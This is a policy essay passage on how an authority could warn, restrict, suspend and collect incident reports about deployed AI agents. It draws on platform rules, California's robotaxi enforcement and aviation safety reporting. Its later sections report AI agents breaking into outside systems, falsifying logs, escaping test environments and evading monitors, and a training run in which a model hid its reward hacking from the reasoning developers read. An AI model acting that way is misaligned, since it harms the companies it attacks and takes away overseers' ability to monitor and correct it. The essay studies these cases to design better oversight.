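Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act explicitly requires online platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, for a reasonable period and after a warning. Platforms must also temporarily stop processing reports from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones, after warning them. Small companies are generally exempt.

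Article 23 sets no fixed number of strikes. A platform has to consider how many violations there were, what share they made up of everything the user posted or reported, how serious they were and, where possible, what the person intended. Considering the share as well as the number protects busy users, just as dividing by exposure protects busy agents. It also protects people who report often and mostly accurately, which Ye and Steinhardt's formula does not. The platform must publish its policy with examples and say how long suspensions last.

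The limit to "manifestly" illegal content and unfounded reports protects people who misjudge a difficult case, but it would be too narrow for AI agents. A purchasing agent can cause a long series of small losses without doing anything manifestly illegal. An authority could still apply the "manifestly unfounded" standard to people who report agents.

### Warning the company behind an agent

A person who learns that Facebook deleted their comment can simply behave better, but an agent whose deployer is warned will repeat its mistake at the same rate until somebody changes its instructions, tools or model. The authority should therefore not expect four out of five agents to stop after a warning, and it should send the warning while the fault is still minor and easy to fix.

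A useful notice about the furniture maker's €1,100 order would include the log of the order, the €1,000 limit in the register and the sanction for another overspend. Without the log, the company might not be able to tell whether the agent misread the price or added delivery costs afterwards. Instead of requiring a training course, the authority could lift the warning once the company's payment system had rejected a test order for €1,100. The warning should cover only that type of fault, as on YouTube, so the company would still get a fresh warning if the agent later sent an order to the wrong supplier.

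Sanctions should also restrict the function that went wrong. If the agent keeps overspending, the authority could lower its spending limit or require a person to approve its orders. Stopping it from emailing suppliers would repeat Meta's mistake with the Instagram account.

As in the French model, a deployer that expects only a warning for its first incident has less reason to test its agent beforehand. The authority should therefore reserve warnings for minor incidents and give points immediately for serious ones, such as the €9,000 laptop order.

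An authority could test its warnings more rigorously than most platforms have. It could randomly send half of the deployers with minor incidents a brief notice and the other half a detailed one with the log, then compare the two groups' incidents per million tasks. It could also compare deployers just above the minimum loss for a warning with those just below it. If the warned deployers do no better than the others, the warnings aren't working, even if few of the warned deployers reoffend. Repeated restrictions on an agent whose registered instructions, permissions and model version haven't changed would also be a bad sign.

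## Restricting or suspending a system that is in use

If an agent keeps causing incidents after a warning, the authority can slow it down, remove some of its tools, require a person to approve its actions, confine it to certain tasks or stop it completely. The choice also affects people who had no part in the incidents. For example, if the authority stops an agent that orders timber for a furniture maker and nobody else places the orders, customers' tables will arrive late.

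*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) distinguishes capability sanctions from participation sanctions. A capability sanction reduces what an agent can do, such as by revoking a tool, closing a communication channel or removing its access to shared memory. A participation sanction reduces its dealings with others. Under "soft exclusion", the agent keeps running under closer scrutiny but is limited to a few counterparties or to low-value business. "Hard exclusion" removes it for a set time or number of interactions, and debarment removes it permanently.

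Idowu and colleagues had colluding agents in mind, but their categories also fit an agent that overspends or deletes files. They offer little evidence that such restrictions work. The one experiment they describe in detail, by Chica and colleagues, penalised simple pricing algorithms that were still learning, whereas most deployed language models don't learn while in use.

| Step | Closest category | What it contains | Cost to people who depend on the agent | What it misses |
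|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower rate | Soft exclusion | The number of incidents per day | Work queues up and urgent orders arrive late | A single disastrous action |
| Fewer tools | Capability sanction | Any harm that needs the missing tool | Staff do that part of the work by hand | Misuse of the remaining tools |
| Human approval | Capability sanction | Mistakes that a person can spot beforehand | Staff time, and a delay on every request | Mistakes that look normal |
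| Narrower tasks | Soft exclusion | Faults that affect one kind of work | The excluded work goes back to staff | Faults that affect all its work |
| Full stop | Hard exclusion | Everything the agent does | All its work stops at once | Harm from tasks left half done |

Slowing an agent down is easy, but it usually leaves a lot of work undone for each incident it prevents. Agent A, the retailer's customer service agent, does 5 million tasks and causes ten incidents a day. Halving its workload would prevent five incidents a day and leave 2.5 million tasks undone, or 500,000 for every incident prevented. A speed limit is more useful against an agent that repeats the same mistake, because it gives somebody time to notice, but it would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted the database in about nine seconds.

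Human approval quickly becomes too expensive as more tasks require it. If a person spent one minute on each of agent A's tasks, the retailer would need more than 10,000 full-time reviewers. If only large refunds needed approval, and they were one task in 1,000, ten or eleven reviewers would be enough. Reviewers who see hundreds of correct requests a day may also start approving requests without reading them.

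The authority should therefore choose the narrowest step that addresses the fault, and it does not have to try the steps in order. If an agent deletes a database, for example, the authority could immediately remove its permission to delete but still let it write code.

### California before 2026: suspend, revoke or negotiate

Until April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had no intermediate steps to take against a driverless car company and could only suspend or revoke its permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. The DMV normally had to give a company 15 days' written notice before taking away a testing permit, under the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit*.

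The DMV had used these powers against only two companies. In October 2021, a rounding error shut down the driving system of a Pony.ai test car, and less than three seconds later the car hit a centre divider and a traffic sign. Pony.ai lost its permit after the crash. It corrected the code at once but did not get a permit back until late 2022, and that permit required a safety driver in the car.

The other company was Cruise, a robotaxi business owned by General Motors. In August 2023, just after another state agency had let Cruise run its service around the clock, its cars blocked emergency crews, stalled at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to take the whole service off the road, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

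That agreement reduced how much Cruise's cars drove but did not fix their driving. On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV withdrew the company's driverless permits later that month, partly over an allegation that Cruise had misled officials by pausing the video of the crash before the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had shared the full video.

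The Assembly's paper calls the DMV's action a revocation in one place and a suspension in another. It was formally a suspension, but Cruise never regained permission to drive without a human, and General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi service. A temporary stop may become permanent because a company can lose its investors and customers while it waits.

Halving the fleet was equivalent to slowing an agent down. At best, it halved the chance of a crash like the one in October. A restriction aimed at the fault might have done more, but nobody had reported that fault in August, and the DMV could not have imposed one without the company's consent.

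### The new restrictions and notices

The California DMV gained intermediate powers to restrict autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. The DMV can also shorten a company's hours of operation or require a test driver or support staff in the car. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has dealt with the problem.

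Most of these powers have an equivalent for AI agents. A fleet limit corresponds to a cap on instances, a ban from certain roads to a ban on certain tasks, and a requirement for a test driver to a requirement for human approval. Limits on hours could be useful too. If the furniture maker's agent could order only while the purchasing staff were at work, they could notice a strange order, and the company would lose little because most suppliers are closed at night.

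Local emergency officials can also declare a temporary no-go area, for example around a fire. Within two minutes of receiving the officials' message, the company must tell its cars to leave or avoid the area. If cars enter anyway, the DMV may restrict or suspend the permit. The no-go order is a good model for agents because a human official makes the decision and software carries it out quickly.

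Police can now report individual offences to the DMV through a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which replaced the traffic ticket in the original bill. The notice records the alleged violation, the number plate, the time and place, and confirmation that the car was driving itself. The officer leaves it in the car with the registration papers. The company then has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer believed the driving clearly endangered others and marked the notice for priority review.

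Police have been able to issue these notices since 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Covington and The Washington Times (2026). The Assembly's paper gives 1 January, which is probably a mistake, because the DMV adopted the rules only in April. The DMV's announcement gives no date for the notices but says that parts of the rules take effect in stages.

The notices have two weaknesses. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV relies on the accused company to forward the evidence. A notice also carries no set penalty. The DMV told reporters that it would investigate each one and might restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the company could not fix the problem, but it has not committed to doing so after a set number of notices. An authority for AI agents should receive reports directly from suppliers and other outsiders, and ask the deployer only for its response.

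### Waymo's removal from the freeways

On 11 November 2026, the DMV used its new powers to bar Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, but let them continue on other streets. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV judged the cars an "imminent hazard", citing their "recurring incursions" into "active construction zones".

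After its cars drove into construction zones on 18 May, Waymo stopped its freeway service in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company filed a recall in June describing more than a dozen such incidents. Waymo updated the software and returned to the freeways in late July.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and that no car hit anything. California's order banning Waymo from state freeways was still not premature, because a car at freeway speed could easily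 kill a construction worker. Waiting for an injury would have repeated the mistake of rules that count only confirmed harm.

The DMV seems to have issued the order because the incidents continued after Waymo had repaired the software and accepted earlier restrictions. No set number of incidents triggered it. A points scheme could reflect this by assigning more points to a fault that returns after a declared repair.

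A threshold might also have led to a restriction sooner. In its recall at the end of November, Waymo reported eleven entries into closed freeway lanes since 1 October. If these were spread evenly up to the DMV's order, the third happened around 12 October, more than three weeks before the Burlingame incident. A rule that banned freeway driving after the third entry could have prevented the later ones if Waymo had reported each entry promptly.

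California's authority ends at the state line, but Waymo paused its freeway service everywhere. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The wider pause made sense because cars in Phoenix with the same fault would be no safer than those in California. An authority that restricts a model version in one country should tell its counterparts elsewhere, because it can't count on every company to extend the restriction voluntarily.

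Waymo still provides more than half a million trips a week on other streets, so the main effect on passengers is a longer journey. The company also continues to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). This lets Waymo collect evidence that a repair works, which it would struggle to do under a full suspension. The DMV set no date for lifting the order, which was apparently still in force in early December.

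### What software can decide

California's officials took six days to act after the incident near Burlingame. In that time, agent A would do 30 million tasks and cause about 60 more incidents. For fast-moving agents, software may have to impose the first restriction before anyone reviews the case.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI told two Democratic members of Congress that its engineers were developing an automated shutdown for AI systems that behave unsafely. The Thai news agency InfoQuest reported this in *OpenAI พัฒนาระบบปิด AI อัตโนมัติ หลังพบกรณีเอเจนต์หลุดการควบคุม* (2026). OpenAI also promised to monitor more closely which tools its models use and what steps they take. Greg Casar, one of the two members, criticised the company for not supplying the logs of the attack.

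Whether such a system is useful depends heavily on how often it raises false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of agent A's incidents and wrongly flags only one harmless task in 100,000. Each day it would raise nine correct alarms and 50 false ones. If every alarm automatically suspended the whole agent for an hour while somebody investigated, the suspensions would add up to 59 hours in a 24-hour day, so the agent would hardly ever run. If each alarm held up only the suspicious task, and a person took ten minutes to check it, the retailer would need about ten hours of staff time a day, which is quite practical.

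The sequential score also raises false alarms, far more at a threshold of 3 than at 6.9. Software could therefore impose a mild restriction, such as a lower spending limit, when the score reaches 3. At 6.9 it could alert an official, who would decide whether to suspend the agent.

People can also set off automatic stops on purpose. In 2023, activists immobilised robotaxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. A competitor could try to stop the furniture maker's agent by sending it messages that the monitor would mistake for an attack.

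Automatic triggers work best for facts that a program can check without interpretation, such as an order above the registered limit or an attempt to leave a closed test environment. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, launched in September 2026, confines each agent to an isolated environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine one that tries to get out. The hardware is separate because an agent that has taken over the computer it runs on might otherwise disable the quarantine.

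Software is much less suited to deciding who caused an incident or whether thousands of other deployments should stop too. A person should make those decisions and give reasons that the company can contest. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would also leave the decision to people, by letting officials order a company to shut down a model that endangers lives or the economy.

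### When to stop first and review later

Suspending an agent before the review is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of another incident before the review ends, *H* is the harm it would do, and *C* is the cost of stopping the agent for that time.

A one-month suspension would cost the furniture maker €10,000, so a two-day stop costs about €670. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of ordering unwanted laptops again within those two days, and returning them would cost €900. The expected loss is €90, so the company should lower the spending limit and keep the agent running. Suppose another agent, equally expensive to stop, has deleted a customer database. A 1% chance of a second deletion, which would cost €500,000, is an expected loss of €5,000, so the authority should stop the agent immediately unless it can remove the tool the agent used.

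These figures will be guesses in a real emergency. The deployer and its customers bear the losses from a stop, while the next incident may harm a supplier or a stranger. The deployer therefore has a reason to overestimate *C* and underestimate *p*, so the authority should make its own estimates.

Some incidents also make it impossible to estimate the danger. If an agent has falsified its logs, as some of OpenAI's agents did, investigators can't tell what else it has done. The same applies if the company hides evidence, as the DMV suspected Cruise of doing. An agent that has escaped its permitted environment may be acting where nobody is watching. In these cases, the authority should stop the agent first, even if the known damage is small.

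If the alarm is false, the deployer then loses a few days' work, and the harm is much greater if the agent does something urgent, such as booking ambulances. Every emergency stop should therefore expire after a short period, perhaps 48 hours, unless a named official reviews the evidence and extends it. The deadline also protects the company if the authority is slow to investigate after stopping an agent.

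### Unfinished tasks

Suspending an agent suddenly can cause new incidents. When the furniture maker's agent stops, it may have ordered timber without arranging delivery, or cancelled one supplier before confirming a replacement. Stopping forty instances could leave forty such problems, and the staff may not know about any of them.

California DMV rules require a company to describe how its self-driving car will come to a controlled stop if the driving system fails. The car should move out of active traffic lanes where practicable, and it may keep driving until it reaches a suitable place. The aim is a "minimal risk condition", a state in which the car is unlikely to cause a crash while it waits for help.

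When a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped in the road 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. Nobody had suspended the cars, but a badly planned suspension could cause the same problems by stopping many cars at once.

For an agent whose fault is not urgent, the furniture maker could carry out a suspension in this order:

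1. The agent accepts no new tasks.
2. It completes or cancels tasks that don't involve the fault, within a set time.
3. It gives a named employee a list of everything still open, including promises to suppliers.
4. The company revokes the agent's passwords and access tokens, and preserves its logs.
5. The company tells suppliers whom to contact instead.

If the agent is dangerous, the fourth step has to come first. The employee must then reconstruct the open tasks from the logs and the suppliers' records, because an agent that may be faulty or deceptive can't be trusted to list them. Deployers should therefore keep a running list of open tasks outside the agent's control. A hospital or power company would also need trained staff or a different system ready to take over, and the authority should check that this backup is in place before the agent starts work.

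When the DMV suspended a company's deployment permit, an earlier version of the California Code of Regulations required the company to tell every owner of its vehicles and explain why. A developer whose model version is suspended should do the same for its deployers, who may otherwise think their own software has failed.

### Models that nobody can recall

A restriction on a model version works only if someone can enforce it on the computers running the model. When a developer keeps a model only on its own servers, every request passes through those servers, so the developer can block one deployment or all of them within minutes. The developer has no such control over an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and run them on other computers.

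If the authority suspends such a model, the developer and platforms such as Hugging Face can remove the file from their websites. This prevents some new downloads but leaves every existing copy working. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Cloud companies could search their servers for the faulty file by its hash, but even a slight change to the weights changes the hash. The European Commission's power to request the recall of a model would have little practical effect here.

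The authority would have to act against each deployment separately, through the services it depends on. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digital certificate for every deployment, which insurers, hospitals and other organisations could check before dealing with it. A certificate could be "approved with conditions", such as extra logging or a human veto, and the issuer could suspend it after a serious incident and publish the change. The scheme is only a design, but it would probably work for the furniture maker's agent, because the agent is of little use if suppliers and the bank refuse its orders.

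It would not stop an agent that needs nobody's cooperation, such as one that looks for weaknesses in other people's software from a private computer. Blycha and colleagues also warn about unregistered agents that can copy themselves. They cite Anthropic research from October 2026 suggesting that models may be able to do this without access to a data centre. If an agent spread this way, even a willing deployer might not find every copy.

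For open-weight models, the most important decision comes before release. An authority can require tests, or ask the developer to offer the model through its own servers for a few months and publish the weights only if the incident rate stays low. Such a trial period would delay the benefits of open models, including for researchers who need the weights to study how a model works. It also can't reveal faults that appear only after somebody modifies the weights.

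An authority can test its suspensions with drills. It could order a deployer to stop a low-risk agent without warning, then measure how long the last instance takes to stop and how many tasks nobody takes over. California's two-minute limit for clearing an emergency area is a reasonable target for agents on a developer's own servers. In real cases, if an agent still places orders after its suspension, the stop has failed. If reviewers reverse most automatic stops, the triggers are too sensitive. An authority that only warns companies or suspends them completely probably lacks intermediate powers, as California's DMV did in 2023.

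## Keeping incident reports coming

An authority can only warn, restrict or suspend an agent if it hears about the agent's incidents. A timber supplier will complain if a furniture maker's agent cancels an order after the wood has been cut. But if the agent spends €1,200 on screws against a limit of €1,000, the screw supplier has no reason to complain, and only the furniture maker's logs show the overspend. If the furniture maker gets demerit points for reporting that order, it has a reason to keep quiet.

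### When it pays to report

A company that cares only about cost will report an incident when

*r* < *p* × *h*

where *r* is the penalty for an incident it reports, *p* is the chance that the authority discovers an incident it hides, and *h* is the penalty for a hidden incident that the authority discovers.

Suppose a reported overspend carries four points and the authority discovers one in five hidden overspends. The penalty for a discovered one must then be more than 20 points for hiding to add more points on average than reporting, because 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the penalty were four points either way, hiding an overspend would add an average of 0.8 points, compared with four for reporting it.

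Points alone may not be a large enough penalty for hiding an incident. If the authority suspends an agent at ten points, another ten make no difference unless they lengthen the suspension or bring a fine. Companies also have the strongest reason to hide incidents when they are close to the limit, so reports would stop when the agent most needed watching. If the furniture maker has a clean record, four points might bring a restriction that costs it €500 in staff time, so a penalty of just over €2,500 for hiding the overspend would be enough. If it already has six points, the next four bring a suspension that costs €10,000, and the penalty for hiding would have to exceed €50,000.

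Better detection reduces the penalty the authority needs. If spot checks of payment records raised the chance of discovery to 80%, a penalty of just over €12,500 would be enough even for a company with six points. The authority can also charge less for incidents that companies report themselves.

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that a smaller penalty for self-reported violations need not weaken deterrence. If a company hides an incident and has a 20% chance of receiving 20 points for it, the expected penalty is four points. If the authority gives slightly less than four points for a reported incident, the company will report it but still has almost as much reason to prevent it. The authority also saves the expense of investigating companies that come forward.

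The argument has two limits. If the authority does not penalise reported incidents, the scheme no longer gives the company a reason to prevent them. The argument also assumes the company knows what its agent did. A company that keeps no logs has nothing to report, so the authority should penalise missing logs as heavily as concealment.

### Near misses in American aviation

For one year from 1 January 1968, the FAA promised to take no action against anyone involved in a near midair collision that somebody reported, even if the report revealed a violation. It would also keep names from the public on request. In *FAA's Near Midair Collision Study (1968)*, a circular to pilots and controllers, the agency admitted that many people involved in near collisions might not be reporting them because they feared punishment. As a result, it lacked the basic information to tell how often near collisions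 happened or why.

The FAA later counted about 2,200 reports for 1968. The agency had no reliable earlier figure, so it is hard to say how many of them were due to the immunity. In 1984, when reporting to the FAA no longer brought immunity, the agency recorded only 589 reports, according to Moore (1987) in *Aviation Safety*, a report for Congress. But by then pilots could also report near collisions to NASA, so the two years aren't directly comparable.

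NASA became involved after a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia in December 1974, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. The crew had told United, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

Most aviation organisations opposed the reporting programme that the FAA set up in 1975. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) explains that these organisations thought the FAA had manipulated or left out data in its near-collision study. Pilots were also reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 the FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power over pilots, to collect the reports as an "honest broker". NASA's Connell called the FAA's promise of immunity "the big incentive" for people to report (General Aviation News, 2012).

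NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System first checked each report for crimes, accidents and urgent dangers. It passed on reports of crimes and accidents with the reporter's name. An analyst could phone the reporter for more details, then removed anything that identified the person, aiming to do so within 72 hours of the report's arrival. NASA added the anonymous version to a database and searched it for patterns. One of the system's alerts led a major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slick in wet weather.

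A 1979 review found that the system had met its aim of increasing the flow of information. When asked about the benefits, pilots' groups and other aviation organisations cited significant ones, but the FAA's responses were largely negative.

### Denmark's confidential reports

Denmark provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. A 2001 law required air traffic controllers to report safety incidents and kept their reports confidential. Controllers who reported within 72 hours could not be punished, except in cases such as accidents, sabotage or drug and alcohol abuse. The law also made it an offence to fail to report an incident or to reveal a reporter's identity.

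Reports to Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year under the new law. A rise that large can't be chance, but it doesn't show the effect of immunity alone, because Parliament had made reporting safer and concealment riskier at the same time, in line with the inequality. The new duty probably also led controllers to report many small events that they would never have written up before.

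### Protection for careless operators

One objection to immunity is that it lets careless people escape discipline by filling in a form. Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA, made this argument in 1979 when he proposed to end what he called "blanket immunity". Under the 1976 rules, one report protected everyone involved in the incident from FAA discipline, so a pilot who had made a bad mistake could be protected because a controller had reported it. Bond had to compromise after the aviation community protested.

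The rules already had exclusions. Crimes and accidents got no protection. In cases of recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, the FAA couldn't use the report but could punish the pilot if it found evidence elsewhere. The present rules, which Flying summarises, are narrower. The FAA waives the penalty if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence
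- the FAA has not found the person responsible for another violation in the previous five years
- the person sent NASA a report within ten days.

*FAA's ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* allows extra time for good cause. A pilot can file any number of reports, but the five-year condition stops a repeat offender from using them to escape every penalty. The FAA can still record the violation, even though it imposes no fine or suspension. A points scheme could likewise enter a reported incident in the register without adding points.

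Even with these exclusions, immunity suits pilots better than it suits companies. A pilot who flies carelessly may die in a crash, so pilots have a reason to be careful besides the threat of losing their certificates. When the furniture maker's agent cancels an order late, the supplier bears the loss. If the authority also removes the penalty, the company may have no reason to fix the agent.

Aviation also has a programme for companies, and Southwest Airlines showed how it can fail. The FAA normally drops the fine if an airline discloses an inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation at once and fixes it permanently. In March 2007, Southwest disclosed that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. The aircraft had made nearly 60,000 flights without the inspections, and the airline flew them another 1,451 times after discovering the problem. Six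 of the aircraft turned out to have cracks.

The local FAA office accepted the disclosure without making sure that the violation had stopped. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the office had repeatedly let Southwest disclose violations without checking that the airline had a comprehensive solution. Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million. The programme's terms would have protected passengers if the office had enforced them.

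### Correction instead of punishment

Since 2015 the FAA has applied a similar approach to violations that nobody reported voluntarily. Under its Compliance Program, inspectors first try to correct mistakes caused by flawed procedures, misunderstanding or weak skills. They may require training or a change in a company's procedures instead of seeking a fine or suspension. The agency reserves formal enforcement for intentional or reckless violations, and for people who can't or won't comply.

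The FAA's programme is based on the theory that people will discuss their mistakes more openly if an honest answer usually leads to help. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that the FAA had not evaluated whether the programme was meeting its goals and had put no office in charge of it. A fall in fines would be little evidence of success, because inspectors are instructed to impose fewer of them under the programme.

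A 2021 inspector general's audit involving American Airlines found that the FAA often failed to check the airline's corrections. In 171 of 185 sampled maintenance cases, inspectors had accepted an analysis from the airline that did not identify the true root cause. They had also closed cases before the airline had carried out its repairs. The audit covered only one airline and did not show that fines would have produced better repairs, but it shows how easily a regulator that relies on correction can end up accepting paperwork without checking that the problem was fixed.

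A correction can be easier to test in an AI agent than at an airline. The same kind of test order used to decide whether to lift a warning for overspending would show whether the furniture maker's repair had worked.

### What AI companies must already report

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports only of serious events. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which an industry alliance proposed in August 2026, would cover more.

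| Rule | Who reports to whom | What they report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider to a national authority | Serious incidents | Normally 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread violation or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The model's provider to the AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
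| SB 53 | The developer to California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
| SAFE draft | Members to the exchange | Unauthorised access, leaks and some near misses | Four business days |

The EU deadlines generally start when the provider learns of the incident, and it can send an incomplete report first. A deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must immediately inform the provider and the authorities. These duties will matter mainly once the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply. For models, the Commission's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, including 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

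California makes reporting less damaging to companies by exempting the reports from its public records law. It also protects certain employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, and their warnings make hidden incidents more likely to be discovered. But SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, so if a hidden incident has a 20% chance of being discovered, the expected fine is at most $200,000. A company with billions in revenue might gladly pay that to avoid bad publicity.

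The two laws don't cover most near misses, as well as small overspends. Gomez and colleagues found only one trigger in SB 53 that doesn't require confirmed harm, which applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. One of their ten test cases was an agent platform that had exposed its database. The actual harm was level two or three on their five-point scale, but could have reached four or five if somebody had exploited the weakness.

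Gomez and colleagues point to international aviation rules that require no-blame investigations of near misses, and to banking rules that treat near-miss data as part of risk management. An authority for AI agents could similarly require deployers to report blocked attempts at dangerous actions, such as deleting a live database. As with the blocked laptop order, these reports should not lead to demerit points.

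### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The proposed SAFE working group would let companies report incidents confidentially and learn from each other's failures. *Linux Foundation's Proposing the SAFE Working Group (2026)* describes it as an alternative to blame and enforcement. According to *Axios' Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report when an AI system breaks into somebody else's system or exposes confidential information. They would also have to report an agent that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorised.

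Members would preserve the agent's prompts, actions, permissions and login details. They would publish a preliminary report within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on the repair within 90. According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would also have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data. A company could not avoid these duties by saying that its agent had thought it was in a simulation. That rule is sensible because the agent's belief doesn't reduce the damage to the other company.

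The founders cite NASA's system as their model, but SAFE would lack one of that system's main attractions, a formal safe harbour. A company that disclosed an incident could still face a lawsuit or an official investigation over what it revealed. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. That may be true of security firms, which already exchange information about attackers, but a company has more reason to hesitate before reporting an attack by its own agent, since the report may make it a defendant.

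Nvidia's Justin Boitano compares the software around an agent, which can log everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison is useful, but flight recorders mainly help investigate accidents. NASA's system passes accidents on to others and relies on people to describe near misses that might leave no other trace. SAFE would combine the two roles, and members may be less frank in confidential reports if the same facts must be published a month later.

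How well the draft works also depends on who joins the alliance. It has more than 120 member organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the summer's best-known break-ins, were not members when the draft appeared.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

The leading developers have far more incidents internally than their public disclosures suggest. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article of 26 September based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Agents had got past safeguards, escaped test environments, hijacked websites and tried to avoid monitors. The count includes failed attempts, and most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

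Many of these incidents happened in tests designed to provoke them. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment, where escape was the only way to complete the task. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 attempts. If each attempt earned demerit points, the developer that tested most thoroughly would have the worst record and could most easily improve it by testing less.

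The authority should give no points for incidents that stay inside a closed test. Once an agent reaches an outside system, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the developer should have to report it like any other incident, because the purpose of the test makes no difference to the company the agent broke into.

Outsiders can find some of what developers miss or leave out. In August, two independent testing organisations disclosed more cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had tried to compromise other organisations' systems, sometimes successfully. One of the testers, the UK AI Security Institute, documented 19 actions, according to *Axios' Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing (2026)*. Both developers later admitted that their agents had done more than the companies first reported (*ITPro's OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more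 than first thought*).

An incomplete first report can be honest, because reviewing thousands of long transcripts takes time. A company that fears punishment for every correction will delay its first report until its lawyers are satisfied. The authority should accept corrections without penalty but treat deliberately withholding evidence as concealment. Officials alleged that Cruise withheld crash video in this way.

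### Rules for protected reports

A points scheme could send reports of near misses and incidents from closed tests to a separate body that, like NASA, has no power to impose sanctions. Reports of incidents that harmed outsiders would go to the scheme authority. The separate body would forward reports of crimes and serious harm, and would say so in advance.

Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation. Before pilots' groups agreed to support NASA's system, the FAA removed the names of airlines and the makes and models of aircraft from the data. If an AI database left out the model version, nobody could use it to find a fault shared by everyone who deployed that version. The separate body could keep the version on file and name it only when several unrelated deployers reported the same fault. Even then, outsiders might guess who had reported an unusual incident.

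For incidents that earn points, the authority could greatly reduce the number if the company reported promptly, preserved the logs and passed a test of its repair. A company that reported the same fault again after a fair chance to fix it would receive more points than the first time, but fewer than if it had hidden the repeat. Intentional violations would get no reduction. A report that pushes the total over the limit should not by itself trigger a suspension unless the agent is still dangerous. Otherwise, a company with six points would still have a strong reason to stay silent.

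Ten days is also too long to wait for a report about a busy agent. The retailer's customer service agent causes ten incidents a day, so it would cause another 100 in that time. The retailer's software could report minor incidents to the authority every night, directly from the logs. Employees would then not have to decide whether to report them, although somebody would still have to check that the software recognised the incidents.

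### Silence in a model's reasoning

A similar problem can arise inside an AI model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the task properly. In one small training run at Google, which was not part of any production model, a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

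Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from *Google's Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report (2026)*. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was now calculated without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning.

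If total shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it openly mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Most of the change would therefore be extra cheating that the model did not mention. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

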